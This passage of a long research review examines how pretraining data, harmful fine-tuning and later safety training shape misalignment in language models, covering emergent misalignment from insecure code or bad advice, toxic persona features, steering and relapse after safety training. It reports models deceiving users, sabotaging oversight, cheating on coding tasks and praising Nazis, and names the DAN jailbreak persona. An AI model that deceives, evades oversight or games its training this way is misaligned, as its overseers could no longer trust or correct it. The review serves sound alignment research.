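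So 5.5 billion tokens about AIs misbehaving left the finished assistant better behaved than no intervention. This looks like the 4chan result, and Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation, that early exposure makes bad behaviour easier to target in post-training. The model with good examples throughout was still far better, at 13%, so this result isn't a reason to prefer bad examples to good ones.

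The results in their Appendix B.3 make the explanation less convincing. Tice and colleagues measured the models every 2,000 steps of midtraining, or about every 8.4 billion tokens. The rate for the model with bad examples throughout dropped substantially during the first interval, although its share of bad examples had not changed. They call this drop unexpected. They found no obvious error in their setup that would explain it, and they don't offer another explanation.

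Midtraining comes before any of the safety training, so if part of the improvement had already happened by then, better targeting in post-training can't explain all of it. One guess is that the multiple-choice questions in midtraining taught the model to compare the two options properly, and that a model already trained on thousands of worked scenarios had more to draw on when comparing them.

Post-training had a bigger effect on models that had seen bad examples. It lowered their rates by 23 to 28 points, compared with 10 for the unfiltered model and none for the filtered one. This could be because bad behaviour was easier to target in those models, or because post-training partly overwrites whatever a model learned before, pulling all the models towards the middle. The models with good examples got worse, by 4 to 18 points, which favours the second explanation. But a pull towards the middle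 doesn't explain why the model with bad examples throughout started above the unfiltered model and finished below it.

The comparison with the 4chan experiment is also loose. Li and colleagues treated their models specifically for toxicity. Tice and colleagues' post-training safety data mostly covered toxicity and dangerous user requests, while their test measured deception, self-preservation and the pursuit of power. They attribute the worse scores of the models with good examples to this mismatch. If the mismatch weakened the effect of post-training on those models, it should also have made post-training a poor way to target the bad behaviour.

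### Late examples

Bad examples had a stronger effect the later they came in training. Half a billion tokens of them in midtraining raised the rate at which the base model chose the misaligned option to 67%, and the same amount in the final billion tokens raised it to 74%. Both rates show a clear preference for the misaligned option, unlike the 51% when bad examples were present throughout training. The preference also appeared on the held-out questions.

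Post-training reduced the effect of these late examples but didn't remove it. Both models finished at about 45%, ten points above the unfiltered model. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the gap was still about nine points. These two late insertions are the only ones in the study that left a lasting increase.

The most informative comparison is between the model that saw bad examples throughout and the one that saw them only in midtraining. Both had the same midtraining data, and the only planned difference was that the first had already seen 5 billion tokens of bad examples in pretraining. Its rate was lower both before post-training (51% against 67%) and after it (27% against 45%), so seeing more bad examples made the model better, as long as the extra ones came early.

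Documents about well-behaved AIs partly follow the same pattern. Adding them to pretraining as well as midtraining slightly raised the base model's rate, from 6% to 9%, but lowered the post-trained rate from 24% to 13%. Early exposure therefore helped the finished assistant whether the AIs in the documents behaved well or badly. Perhaps longer exposure to these dilemmas helps, since both kinds of document discuss both options. This would fit the idea that a model needs to represent a choice clearly before later training can influence that choice.

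The apparent benefit of early exposure could instead come from lucky pretraining runs. The unfiltered model and all the models with late examples came from a single run, while each model with examples throughout had its own. Luck would have to have produced the benefit twice, but two runs are a small sample.

Bad examples made up half of the data in the final billion tokens, compared with 1% in midtraining, so the larger effect on the base model could come from either the higher share or the later position. After post-training, though, the two models differ by only one point. The higher share and later position should both have made the final-billion model worse, so neither seems to matter much once the documents arrive late. The text kept the same form throughout, so timing has some effect independent of form.

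The results also limit how far the voice explanation applies, because the documents changed a finished assistant's answers even though they weren't replies to a user. But the documents were about AI systems, and the tests of the base models addressed the model as an AI, so documents about someone else might well have had less effect.

### How far to trust the result

Tice and colleagues trained each model once, which is understandable at roughly $35,000 per model. Their error bars therefore cover only the different wordings of the questions. They don't show how much the rates would vary if the team repeated the training.

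The test is also crude. The models only choose between two prepared options, which requires no planning or action, and they are too small for tests that involve using tools or working over many steps. Models with similar scores can also respond differently to instructions. Without a system prompt, Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, chose the misaligned option 44% of the time, about as often as the models with late bad examples, although nobody had given it such examples. But asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior lowered Llama 2's rate to 19%, and lowered the rate of the models with late bad examples only to about 42%.

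The smaller Olmo 3 model scored 15% without a system prompt, so more thorough training can help a lot even without special documents. Tice and colleagues didn't try reinforcement learning or safety data about deception and power-seeking, either of which might erase the differences they found.

They did check whether ordinary further training would undo the post-training. They trained the assistants on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming, and misalignment rates stayed about the same. None of this data was harmful, so we learn little from the check about how the models would respond to fine-tuning on harmful data.

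### Early exposure and later harmful fine-tuning

Tice and colleagues tested that separately. They fine-tuned the unfiltered model, the filtered model and the two with examples throughout, each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. They then asked each model the standard open questions for emergent misalignment, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

All four models became broadly misaligned on all three datasets. The rates varied, but no kind of pretraining was consistently better than the others. After narrow fine-tuning on financial advice, even the model pretrained with good examples recommended "absolute censorship to limit cultural and political diversity" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

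The fine-tuned models also did much worse on the two-choice questions. This shows that the two-choice test and the open questions detect some of the same damage, which helps in comparing the two lines of research. The measured differences between models were large before fine-tuning, but they gave no reliable protection against this damage.

The filtered model was trained on little text about AI before post-training, yet it still became misaligned. This suggests that emergent misalignment doesn't depend on stories about evil AIs. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a keyword filter misses some documents and post-training itself consists of conversations with an assistant.

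A model trained only on old text would allow a stricter test. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. That text can't discuss chatbots, although it could include Karel Čapek's 1920 play about a robot uprising. If training on bad advice makes such a model broadly misaligned, modern writing about AI isn't necessary for the effect. The persona explanation would predict this result, because the old texts contain plenty of villains and swindlers.

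Pretraining may still influence which questions a misaligned model answers harmfully. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with assistants that had become misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. Questions that drew more harmful answers from the base model tended to do the same with the misaligned assistant, but the correlation was only about 0.3, so the base model's score accounts for roughly 9% of the variation between questions. The models' activations on a question, recorded before the harmful fine-tuning, predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation. The rest presumably depends partly on the fine-tuning data, because different datasets made the same assistant misaligned on different questions.

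### Tests where early exposure made things worse

Two other experiments suggest that early exposure can make later harm spread further or return sooner. In the more artificial one, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues controlled everything a small model learned (*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, 2026).

The researchers invented a language in which each prompt is a sequence of steps and each task has two valid answers. For one task, the answers are the last step and the first step. They called one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", although neither is harmful. They pretrained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on a mixture of both answers, then fine-tuned it to give the aligned answer everywhere. Finally, they fine-tuned it to give the misaligned answer for one task in one domain (a particular set of steps and rules for ordering them) and measured how far this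 behavior spread to other domains.

Raising the misaligned share of pretraining from 32.5% to 100% barely changed the spread on the easiest task, where it stayed between 15% and 18%. On the hardest task, the spread roughly doubled, from 7% to 15%. It also grew from 20% to 37% as a proportion of the effect in the domain used for fine-tuning, so the increase wasn't just because the model learned the misaligned answer better in that domain.

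A related result may explain why. In another version of the language, the effects of fine-tuning spread more widely on tasks the model had learned well. Askin and colleagues suggest that the model uses the same internal machinery for a familiar task in every domain, so a change in one domain carries over to the rest. More practice with the misaligned answer in pretraining could have built more of that shared machinery for the hard task.

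This experiment is very different from training on toxic text. The lowest share of bad examples tested is about thirty times the share in the study by Tice and colleagues, and at 100% the training data didn't include the aligned answer until the alignment stage. Nothing in the artificial language counts as harmful, either, so there is no villainous persona for a model to learn.

*DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used real harmful requests to fine-tune two copies of Qwen1.5, an open model from Alibaba, at each of three sizes. One copy was fine-tuned only on 1,000 safe responses. The other was fine-tuned first on 1,000 harmful responses to the same requests, then on the safe ones. Both copies ended up equally safe by the usual measure, complying with fewer than 1% of the 320 requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

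The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on harmful responses again. The table shows the percentage of HarmBench requests the models complied with, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size | Harmful examples in the last stage | Safe training only | Harmful, then safe training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 200 | 18.5 | 25.4 |
| 0.5 billion | 1,000 | 26.7 | 29.6 |
| 4 billion | 200 | 32.9 | 44.8 |
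| 4 billion | 1,000 | 40.7 | 41.0 |
| 7 billion | 200 | 43.3 | 47.3 |
| 7 billion | 1,000 | 45.8 | 51.5 |

After 200 examples, the copies with a harmful past had relapsed further at every size. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the gap was 12 points at first and had closed by 800 examples, so its history affected how quickly it relapsed but not how far. The gap for the largest model is less certain because its results after 200 examples varied by 7 or 8 points from run to run, about twice the size of the gap.

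The two copies also differed internally before the relapse. Yang and colleagues translated the models' intermediate activations into lists of the 20 words they most strongly suggested, then used a language model to count the words that named a harmful goal or a means to it. The copies with a harmful past had only slightly more of these words on average. The difference was largest in the 4-billion-parameter model, at about one extra word in every nine or ten lists.

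This suggests that safety training can hide the effects of earlier harmful training without removing them. It doesn't show that toxic *pretraining* has the same effect, because the early harmful training here was fine-tuning on harmful replies. The last stage also drew on the same 1,000 requests as the first, so the copies first trained on harmful replies may have been relearning answers. A copy first trained on 1,000 harmless examples would have shown whether extra training alone makes a model quicker to change. HarmBench also measures whether a model obeys harmful requests, not whether it volunteers bad advice when asked an innocent question.

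### What the model reads last

Bad text near the end of pretraining can make an assistant less fragile if the text also criticises the bad behaviour, as Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) found in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model, partly trained on about 49 billion tokens, and trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source. One source consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques or revisions of those drafts. The others included ordinary web pages, mathematics and writing about how AI should behave.

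All six copies then had the same supervised fine-tuning, after which they refused harmful requests about equally often. Differences appeared only after further training, which was not meant to affect refusals. When the researchers used DPO to make the models more helpful, the refusal rate fell by an average of 32 percentage points for the web copy and 24 for the safety copy. A different update, reinforcement learning on arithmetic, lowered the web copy's rate by 17 points and the safety copy's by 6.

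To test whether position mattered, Lu and colleagues trained two models on the same web text and safety text in opposite orders. The model trained on the safety text last lost an average of 21 points under DPO, and the one trained on it first lost 36. An extra half-billion tokens of web text had eliminated the benefit.

This agrees with Tice and colleagues' finding that late documents have the strongest effect. Text about harm can evidently push a model either way, and the direction probably depends on how the documents treat the bad behaviour. In the bad examples from Tice and colleagues, the AI explains why it rejected the good option. In the safety text, a critique follows the unsafe draft, and a better answer may replace the draft.

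The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier found little difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were, so the protection that survived was a general tendency to refuse. The benefit shrank when the same 500 million tokens followed a longer pretraining run, from 9 points after 49 billion tokens to 3 after 504 billion, where it was smaller than the variation between runs, and to almost nothing after 4 trillion. Developers of full-size models would need far more of this text, if it works for them at all. DPO for helpfulness is also milder than training on thousands of harmful replies, so the safety copy might not have resisted a harmful fine-tune.

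### Steering works in both directions

The benefit in the 4chan experiment was that toxicity became easier to steer *down*. The same property could make it easier to steer up.

Vetter and colleagues have already used steering to both induce and reduce emergent misalignment. Steering single persona features in four open-weight models raised the misalignment rate of well-behaved assistants to as much as 62%. Steering also brought misaligned assistants almost back to normal.

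If toxic pretraining text separates the toxicity direction from other concepts, pushing the model toward or away from toxicity should have fewer side effects. Someone who wanted abusive text could get it with less damage to the model's fluency. Harmful fine-tuning on a few abusive examples might also work better, because it could target a clear direction, as DPO seems to.

A clean direction might also keep the harm from spreading. If the directions for different bad traits are entangled, training on one trait could strengthen the others. A model that clearly separated bad medical advice from malice might learn to give the advice without becoming malicious. The results from the artificial language suggest the opposite, since more early exposure made the misaligned answer spread further, but they are weak evidence about real traits.

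The evidence on relapse doesn't settle the matter either. Yang and colleagues found that earlier training on harmful data made models relapse faster, while Tice and colleagues found no consistent effect of pretraining on emergent misalignment. Both could be right if early exposure mainly affects how fast models relapse. Tice and colleagues compared their models after fine-tuning was complete, and the clearest gap that Yang and colleagues found had disappeared by 800 examples. A comparison after the first 100 or 200 examples might have shown a difference that was gone by the end.

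Fine-tuning the clean and 4chan models on a small but growing number of abusive replies would measure that speed directly. Li and colleagues did not try this.

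## Fine-tuning an assistant on harmful answers

Most harmful fine-tuning experiments start from a finished assistant whose pretraining data is secret, so researchers can vary only the training that comes afterwards. Researchers had already found by 2023 that harmful fine-tuning could misalign a model, as Zhang and colleagues note. Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that narrow harmful training could also cause misbehaviour on unrelated topics. A later version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

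The training data consisted of about 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security hole. The users never asked for insecure code, and the replies never warned them about it. Training made one pass through the data in batches of four, or about 1,500 small updates to the model.

GPT-4o learned to write insecure code, as expected. It also praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions and offered dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Its answers were misaligned 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites this gap as a reason to report the question list with every rate. The lower figure probably better reflects the model's general behavior.

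Secure code had no such effect, and neither did the same insecure code when the user requested it for teaching. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model specialised in programming.

Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment on four models in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. The table gives the average alignment score, out of 100, of the models' answers to the eight questions.

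| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The result is clearer for the OpenAI models, because training on secure code did not harm them. Qwen3 lost 11 points after training on secure code, and its coherence score fell from 99 to 46, lower than the 51 it scored after training on insecure code. Some of the damage to the open models therefore comes from fine-tuning itself rather than from bad content.

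Zhang and colleagues mention that Betley and colleagues also saw signs of the effect in a base model, which has only been pretrained. This is some evidence against a simple explanation, suggested by the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, that narrow fine-tuning erodes an assistant's safety training, since a base model has none to erode. But base models are awkward to test because they readily write villainous text without any fine-tuning, so assistants that never had safety training give better evidence.

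### Bad advice, no safety training and a bare score

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether the misalignment caused by insecure code was specific to code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. Wrong answers in any one of these fields made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers to the same questions did not. The effect was similar across the eight fields, and in each it was larger than the effect of insecure code.

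Fine-tuning on calm, technical answers with subtle errors did slightly more harm than fine-tuning on cartoonish ones. The scoring may explain part of this gap, because models trained on cartoonish answers gave more absurd replies, which are scored as incoherent rather than misaligned. Either way, training text can cause this harm without containing abusive language.

The assistant without safety training was a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o. OpenAI had removed safety-related requests and refusals from its post-training data and rewarded it for answering every request. Before harmful fine-tuning, it already scored 7% on the misalignment test, mainly because of a few narrow faults such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Fine-tuning on wrong answers made it about as broadly misaligned as it made the ordinary GPT-4o. Safety training therefore gave no real protection here, and losing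 it can't be what causes the broad misalignment.

In supervised fine-tuning, the wrong answers came from a model that the researchers had told to be wrong, so the fine-tuned model might also have picked up traces of that instruction from the wording. Reinforcement learning removes this possibility because the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers or insecure code. The model became more misaligned as training went on. It also became less coherent, so the team tested the last version that gave under 5% incoherent answers.

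A single number gives the model very little information about what kind of character to be, yet the model still became broadly misaligned. This suggests that the character was already available and needed only a small push. Here the helpful-only version did become worse than the ordinary one. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more when it learns from its own answers.

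Reasoning models also write out their working before they answer, and the retrained o3-mini's working sometimes contained a name for its new role, such as "bad boy persona", "AntiGPT" or "DAN". DAN, short for Do Anything Now, is a well-known jailbreak in which users ask a chatbot to play a character without rules.

The effect was much weaker in more realistic conditions. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it scored 0% on the main misalignment test, although it deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often. Human-written training data also gave less clear results than the synthetic answers.

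### Finding the toxic persona

To find out what the fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues compared its activations before and after, using a sparse autoencoder.

1. They trained the autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model as it processed pretraining text. Its directions therefore describe what the model represented before it became an assistant.
2. They put the 44 test questions to GPT-4o and to nine misaligned versions of it, then ranked the directions by how much their average activation had risen. They kept the top 1,000.
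3. A direction can rise without causing anything, so they steered GPT-4o along each of the 1,000 to see whether it became misaligned. They also steered the misaligned versions the opposite way to see whether they recovered. Ten directions stood out.
4. They collected the documents that activated each of the ten most strongly and worked out what the documents had in common.

The direction with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Examples in OpenAI's post include captured German airmen laughing about firing on a crowded market square, a schemer in *Harry Potter* fan fiction and a pick-up artist explaining his system. In chat logs, the feature responds most to jailbreaks that ask the assistant to play a character. Its activation rose in every misaligned model they examined and perfectly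 distinguished those models from the aligned ones. It also rose in the model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which had appeared harmless on the main test.

Vetter and colleagues' steering results in four open-weight models, described earlier, make it unlikely that such features are a quirk of GPT-4o.

This finding may explain why the same toxic text can help in pretraining and harm in fine-tuning. In pretraining, the airmen's transcript helped the model learn to predict how a certain kind of person talks, though it wasn't written as an example for a chatbot. Fine-tuning on bad car advice then made the assistant draw on what the model had learned about such people. If this is right, fine-tuning selects from what the model learned in pretraining.

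Steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona made it recommend illegal acts but did not make it give more wrong answers. Because the fine-tuning data contained wrong answers, the toxic persona alone can't explain how the model learned its task. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, and one of those did produce factual errors. The mix of features also depended on the data, with cartoonish answers raising features for sarcasm and subtly wrong ones raising a feature for understatement. It may be more accurate to attribute the model's behaviour to several disreputable personas than to one.

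A follow-up post, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025), examined the features that had *fallen* the most. The largest drop was in a feature most active on the marker that opens every assistant reply and also active on plain explanatory web pages. Restoring it brought misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models, but suppressing it in the original GPT-4o caused little misalignment. Harmful fine-tuning thus seems to both weaken the helpful character and strengthen a harmful one, and weakening the helpful character is not enough on its own to misalign the model.

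### The persona account

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) state this idea most fully in *The Persona Selection Model*. They describe a pretrained model as something like an author who can write many characters, and the assistant as one of those characters, which post-training refines. Like OpenAI, they predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that reply. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's code might be malicious or playing a sarcastic joke, but is unlikely to be a conscientious professional.

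The same reasoning applies to cases that involve no malice. Researchers found that a model trained to use archaic names for birds also gave 38 as the number of US states. A person who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century, when the country had 38 states.

The idea resembles updating a belief on evidence. For two candidate characters, each training example would change the odds like this:

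*new odds of villain = old odds × P(reply | villain) / P(reply | helper)*

Suppose a villain is only twice as likely as a helpful assistant to give a particular bad answer. Twenty such answers multiply the odds that the assistant is a villain by 2²⁰, or about a million, so a few thousand could overcome even a very strong initial expectation that it is helpful. A 4chan post in pretraining barely changes these odds, because the assistant didn't write it. This calculation is only an analogy for training, but it shows how a small data set could outweigh billions of tokens.

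*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a direct test on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model processed the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the same speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the differences in activations reflected the description of the speaker. These differences lay largely in the same few dimensions across four unrelated domains, including code.

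Blocking those dimensions throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, while blocking an equal number of random dimensions left it at 27.5%. Adding the reckless signal to a model that had not been fine-tuned on harmful answers raised its rate from zero to 45.4%, which is higher than the fine-tuned model's rate.

The evidence is strong for a single model, but blocking the dimensions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. The block may have removed its ability to play any bad adviser, so broad misalignment could hardly have appeared. Blocking the dimensions only after the harmful fine-tuning removed just 36% of the misalignment. The dimensions also came from a finished assistant, so the experiment doesn't show that pretraining created them. The best evidence that it did is still that Wang and colleagues found their features with an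 autoencoder trained on the base model.

### Good answers afterwards

If harmful fine-tuning selects a character the model already had, a little good data should restore the original one. As described earlier, 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment that insecure code had caused in GPT-4o. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, reducing the misalignment rate to 0.5%, even though the insecure code had nothing to do with health.

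A strict calculation of odds ignores the order of the evidence, so 120 good answers could hardly outweigh 6,000 bad ones. Yet they did, so training evidently gives far more weight to what came last. Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers to focus on checking the data used near the end of training.

This supports the idea that timing explains much of the apparent conflict between the pretraining and fine-tuning results. If Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad car advice and then on a few hundred good answers before testing it, they might have found almost no effect.

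The repair was less complete than it appears from the headline rate. The model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

In *Conditional misalignment*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard questions. But when a system prompt told them to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, they gave misaligned answers again, even after all 10,000 examples. The request was harmless and resembled the original training data only in form. The last stage of training therefore seems to set the assistant's default behaviour without erasing what it learned before. This also fits Yang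 and colleagues' model copies that were earlier trained on harmful data, which looked safe but relapsed faster.

### Distance from the training data

A rival account centres on how the misbehaviour depends on the form of a request. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the 4chan experiment, argue that talk of an evil persona obscures a more ordinary pattern, in which a model fine-tuned on some prompts behaves in the new way on similar prompts and less so on dissimilar ones.

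They measured similarity before the harmful fine-tuning. Each prompt produces a list of activations, *a*, in a middle layer of the model. Averaging these lists over all the training prompts gives a central point, *μ*, and the distance of a test prompt from the training data is

*d = 1 − cos(a, μ)*

which is 0 if the two point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The test prompts were 822 real requests from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. The team chose them because a model told to be evil could answer them harmfully. After fine-tuning, GPT-5.4 rated how evil each answer was on a scale of 0 to 100.

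Across 12 combinations of model and data set, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73. A value of −1 would mean that evilness always fell as distance rose. Before fine-tuning, the models showed almost no correlation (−0.07), so the relationship came from the fine-tuning and not from differences in how provocative the prompts were.

The figure overstates how well distance predicts any single answer. Li, Dai and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged them in groups of up to 20, which removes most of the variation between individual prompts. They also reported the best layer for each model, though the pattern held across many layers.

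In three of the four data sets (medical, financial and sports advice), the more open-ended prompts were also closer to the training data. Open-ended prompts leave more room for an evil answer, so any effect of distance may partly be due to open-endedness. For insecure code, distance and open-endedness were not strongly linked in this way.

Next, the team changed the format of the training data while keeping its content. They turned bad medical advice into code that returns the same advice, and rewrote insecure code as conversational tips. The code versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average than the advice versions. The difference in format could also explain why Wang and colleagues found insecure code less harmful than bad advice, since the standard test questions look much more like requests for advice than like programming tasks. Wang and colleagues attributed their result to how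 they had generated the data.

Format also affects the model's internals. In Olmo 3.1, the misalignment direction learned from medical advice was very similar to the one learned from financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77) but unrelated to the one learned from insecure code (−0.04). In the model trained on medical advice, removing the insecure-code direction raised the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the medical-advice direction lowered it to 1.3%. A single villain persona shared by all misaligned models would not produce these results.

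### Does an evil prompt look the same?

The most direct argument against the persona account comes from comparing fine-tuned models with models that were only prompted to be evil. If fine-tuning switches on a general evil character, the two should misbehave on the same kinds of prompt. Li, Dai and colleagues tried telling the model to be evil in a system prompt and, separately, giving it eight examples of evil answers before the question. The table gives the correlation between evilness and distance from the insecure-code data, this time on 2,000 unfiltered prompts.

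| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Evil system prompt | Eight evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |
| Average | −0.75 | −0.08 | +0.43 |

On average across the four models, only fine-tuning shows the expected pattern. But the evil prompt's average correlation of −0.08 includes both a strong positive and a strong negative correlation, and Olmo fits the pattern as closely when told to be evil as after fine-tuning. Four models are too few to say which is typical.

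The comparison also rests on the assumption that a persona must apply everywhere. An explicit instruction to be evil covers the whole conversation, but a persona learned from 6,000 coding tasks might be strongest on prompts that resemble those tasks. *Conditional misalignment* interprets its results this way, as "conditional personas". The distance results rule out a uniform switch to an evil character, but not a character that appears more readily in some contexts than in others.

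Distance also predicts poorly in some cases. When Li, Dai and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of a question, the evilness of the answers changed greatly in ways that distance couldn't predict. Its predictions were similarly poor when they paraphrased the question. They got moderate correlations, from 0.33 to 0.75, by fitting a new direction to the fine-tuned model's own evilness scores. This predictor is useful, but it needs data from after the fine-tune, so it loses the main advantage of distance, which can be measured beforehand.

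### An inconsistent character

If a model has taken on a coherent villain persona, it should describe itself as a villain. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this on versions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fine-tuned on six kinds of bad data. Each model was given descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled more.

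Models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice picked the misaligned description in at least 96% of trials. Models trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always picked the aligned one, but they also gave harmful answers. In ten attempts at each question, the models trained on bad security and legal advice gave at least one harmful answer to 97% and 92% of questions, about the same as the first group. The insecure-code model did so for 65%.

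The two groups also differed in which answers they picked as their own. The researchers showed each model one of its real answers and an invented alternative, and asked which it would be more likely to write. When the real answer was very harmful, the model trained on financial advice chose it 99% of the time, but the insecure-code model chose it only 14% of the time. The insecure-code model chose its own harmless answers 97% of the time.

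Self-description and behaviour seem to depend on separate directions inside the model, which Weckauff and colleagues found to be nearly at right angles. A defender of the persona account could say that some villains lie about themselves, or that some personas are careless rather than wicked. Both are plausible, but if the account allows the model to describe itself either way, it doesn't predict which description the model will give.

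Costa and Vicente suggest that fine-tuning also damages a model's general ability to play characters. They asked models to answer a 30-item moral questionnaire in the role of each of 100 people, such as a Himalayan tour guide, and repeated every question ten times. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning and in 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Its answers to the same question in the same role also varied more.

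Much of this damage comes from fine-tuning in general. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on secure code raised its extreme ratings to 48%. Across four models, the researchers' measure of consistency fell by 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code and by 60% after fine-tuning on secure code. The difference suggests that harmful data does some additional damage, but much less than the raw figures for insecure code imply.

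One comparison is more direct evidence against the idea that the fine-tuned models simply adopt a villain's character. When Costa and Vicente asked the original models to play toxic characters, the models' ratings for care and fairness dropped. In most of the models trained on insecure code, these ratings stayed high, along with nearly all the others. These models' ratings had become extreme and indiscriminate, but they did not reflect a toxic person's moral views.

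### What would separate the accounts

The two accounts mostly explain different things. Distance predicts where the new behaviour will appear but not what it will be, because Li, Dai and colleagues calculate distance from the prompts alone. Good and bad answers to the same medical questions therefore give the same distances, but only the bad ones make a model suggest robbing a bank. The persona account explains why training on wrong advice about cars should lead to crime rather than just more wrong advice about cars, but it is much less able to explain why one prompt brings out the villainous persona and a paraphrase of it does not.

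A good test would therefore keep the training questions fixed and change only the character that the answers imply. Wang and colleagues came close to this by comparing two kinds of wrong answer. Models trained on the subtle errors were less likely to recommend illegal acts or to be absurd, so the content of the answers clearly affects which misbehaviour spreads. A sharper comparison would use equally wrong answers from a malicious, a careless and a sincerely mistaken adviser. If the persona account is right, these should produce different kinds of misbehaviour, and sincere mistakes should do the least harm.

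Changing the format while keeping the content tests the distance account, but the comparison needs a further control. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice in one domain and measured unsafe answers both there and in other domains. The two rates followed a simple rule:

*Φ⁻¹(rate outside) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate inside)*

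Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. The slope β measures how readily the behaviour spreads. With a slope of 0.5, raising the rate inside the training domain from 50% to 84% might raise the rate outside it from 16% to 31%.

For a given pair of domains, roughly the same line fitted models from different families, with exceptions. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. If a format causes less misalignment in other domains, the model may therefore just have learned the bad behaviour less thoroughly. To show that format itself limits the spread, researchers would have to compare versions that misbehave equally often in their own training domain.

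The slopes differed between pairs of domains, which fits the distance account. But Mukherjee and colleagues also trained models to be sycophantic, meaning to flatter and agree with the user. Sycophancy learned from legal questions appeared about as often on questions about finance, security and sport as on legal ones. Distance between prompts can't easily explain why one trait fades outside its domain and another doesn't, so the nature of the trait must matter too.

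They found they could change the slope for unsafe advice by updating only the last three layers of the model. When they trained a model on bad medical advice and tested it on do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.37 if they updated the last three layers and 0.63 if they updated the first three. A model could thus learn the bad medical advice while giving less bad advice on other topics. The persona account may explain why. Steering towards unsafe answers works best in the middle layers, and changes to only the last few layers come too late to affect the middle ones.

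The most decisive experiment would remove most text about cruel or dishonest people from the pretraining data. If fine-tuning elicits a character learned in pretraining, the resulting model should be harder to misalign broadly, even if it learns the narrow bad advice just as well. On the distance account, the removal should matter only if it changes which prompts the model represents as similar. Tice and colleagues' filtered model doesn't settle the question, because the filter removed text about AI and left in text about human villains.

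## Fine-tuning on answers that are crude but accurate

The 4chan posts were abusive and the harmful fine-tuning answers were mostly polite, so comparing their effects doesn't separate the effect of bad language from that of bad advice. One way to separate them is to train an assistant to give accurate answers in crude language. The closest attempts appeared on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers post early results. They are small, informal studies, mostly one person's work, and their results are not conclusive.

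### Swearing in factual answers

The most direct test is *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*. It uses swearing because assistants avoid it even though many people don't consider it immoral. ChatGPT, Claude and Llama 3.1 swore only when explicitly told to, not when asked to imitate a drill sergeant or a biker.

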